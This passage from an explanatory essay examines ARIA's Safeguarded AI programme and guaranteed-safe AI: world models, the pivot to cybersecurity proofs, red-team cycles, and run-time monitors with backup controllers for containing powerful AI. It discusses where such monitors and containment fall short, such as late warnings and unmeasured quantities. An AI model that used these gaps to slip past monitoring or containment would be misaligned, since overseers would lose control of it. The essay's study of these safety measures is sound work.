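Dalrymple and colleagues compare their proposal to the safety rules for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. They also report that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4 percent per decade. The bridge example supports their case for theory, but bridge engineers could also study the collapses, and some AI failures might be too serious to learn from in this way. Even the nuclear weapons laboratories, which no longer run full tests, rely on records of earlier ones.

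Engineers establish a simulation's credibility for one context of use at a time, so their methods carry over best to AI systems with narrow tasks. In the same article, Ammann similarly considers the approach best suited to areas with solid science and little chaos, such as managing power grids or supply chains, and poorly suited to chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do.

Ammann hopes that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. Each application would need its own evidence, and so would the interactions between them. A grid controller and an electricity-trading system might each be safe in a model where the other's behavior stays the same, but still cause a blackout together.

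### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple first directed. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) set out the original plan. Developers would keep frontier AI inside a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI applications with mathematical guarantees of safety in their contexts of use.

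In November 2025 ARIA stopped the programme's £18 million machine-learning strand and put more effort into tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application, according to the programme's page.

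In May 2026 Ammann, now the programme's director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which adds that international agreement on "gatekeepers", which would let powerful AI act only through verified channels, had become less likely. ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI and the urgency of cyber defence. The change also moves the programme to an area where the world model is much easier to write.

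ARIA's £20 million call for cybersecurity proposals (2026) explains that an attacker who can only send data over a network has to exploit the behaviour of code on a processor, both of which people designed. If engineers can specify all acceptable behaviour and prove that the code stays within it, that attacker has nothing to exploit. Even for these designed systems, the model has gaps, because the only description of a processor's behaviour is often an ambiguous document hundreds of pages long.

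The call excludes attacks that deceive staff or exploit misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels (leaks through effects such as power use). ARIA estimates that 30 to 40 percent of cyberattack costs come from attacks that do not rely on phishing, social engineering or compromised suppliers. Other defences would therefore have to prevent most of the losses, even if the proofs were perfect.

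ARIA also plans to test its assumptions in eight-week cycles. Teams will spend six weeks building and verifying software, then a separate team will spend a week trying to break it, because the specification may be incomplete and the threat model may omit real attacks. This team's attacks are the programme's closest equivalent to validation experiments. The cut-off for applications is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

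The new thesis also calls for run-time monitoring, which checks whether incoming observations agree with the mathematical model. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed that a trustworthy backup take over when the observations and the model disagree, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds considers monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. This is unfair to guarantees that depend on a model, because they hold only if the model applies, and monitoring checks whether it still does.

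Monitoring works only if it leaves enough time to act. In the tank with the second pipe, a monitor could detect that the level was rising faster than 5 centimetres a second. If it closed the valve at 3 metres, the level would stop at 4.6 metres at most, but a warning at 3.8 metres could come too late. A monitor also can't detect errors in quantities that nobody measures, and no backup can undo the release of a virus.

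### When proofs become cheap

Proofs used to be a major obstacle. ARIA reports that verifying seL4, an operating system kernel with 9300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. AI is changing this quickly. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Users do not have to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small, separate program can check it.

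Making proofs easier to produce does not make the world model more accurate. If a proof has a 1 percent chance of containing a mistake and its world model has a 5 percent chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the guarantee has about a 6 percent chance of failing. Perfect proofs would reduce this only to 5 percent. Ammann writes similarly in the thesis that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

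AI can help with the model too, by writing candidate models, looking for missing effects and suggesting experiments. But someone still has to run the experiments, and some, like the one on the offshore wind turbine, take years however fast the AI works. If proofs become easier to produce, there could also be far more guarantees, each with assumptions that people need to check.

Ammann suggests that verification in fields such as climate, epidemics and economics may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This could still expose contradictions between the parts of a large model. But two internally consistent epidemic models can predict very different numbers of deaths, and choosing between them requires data.
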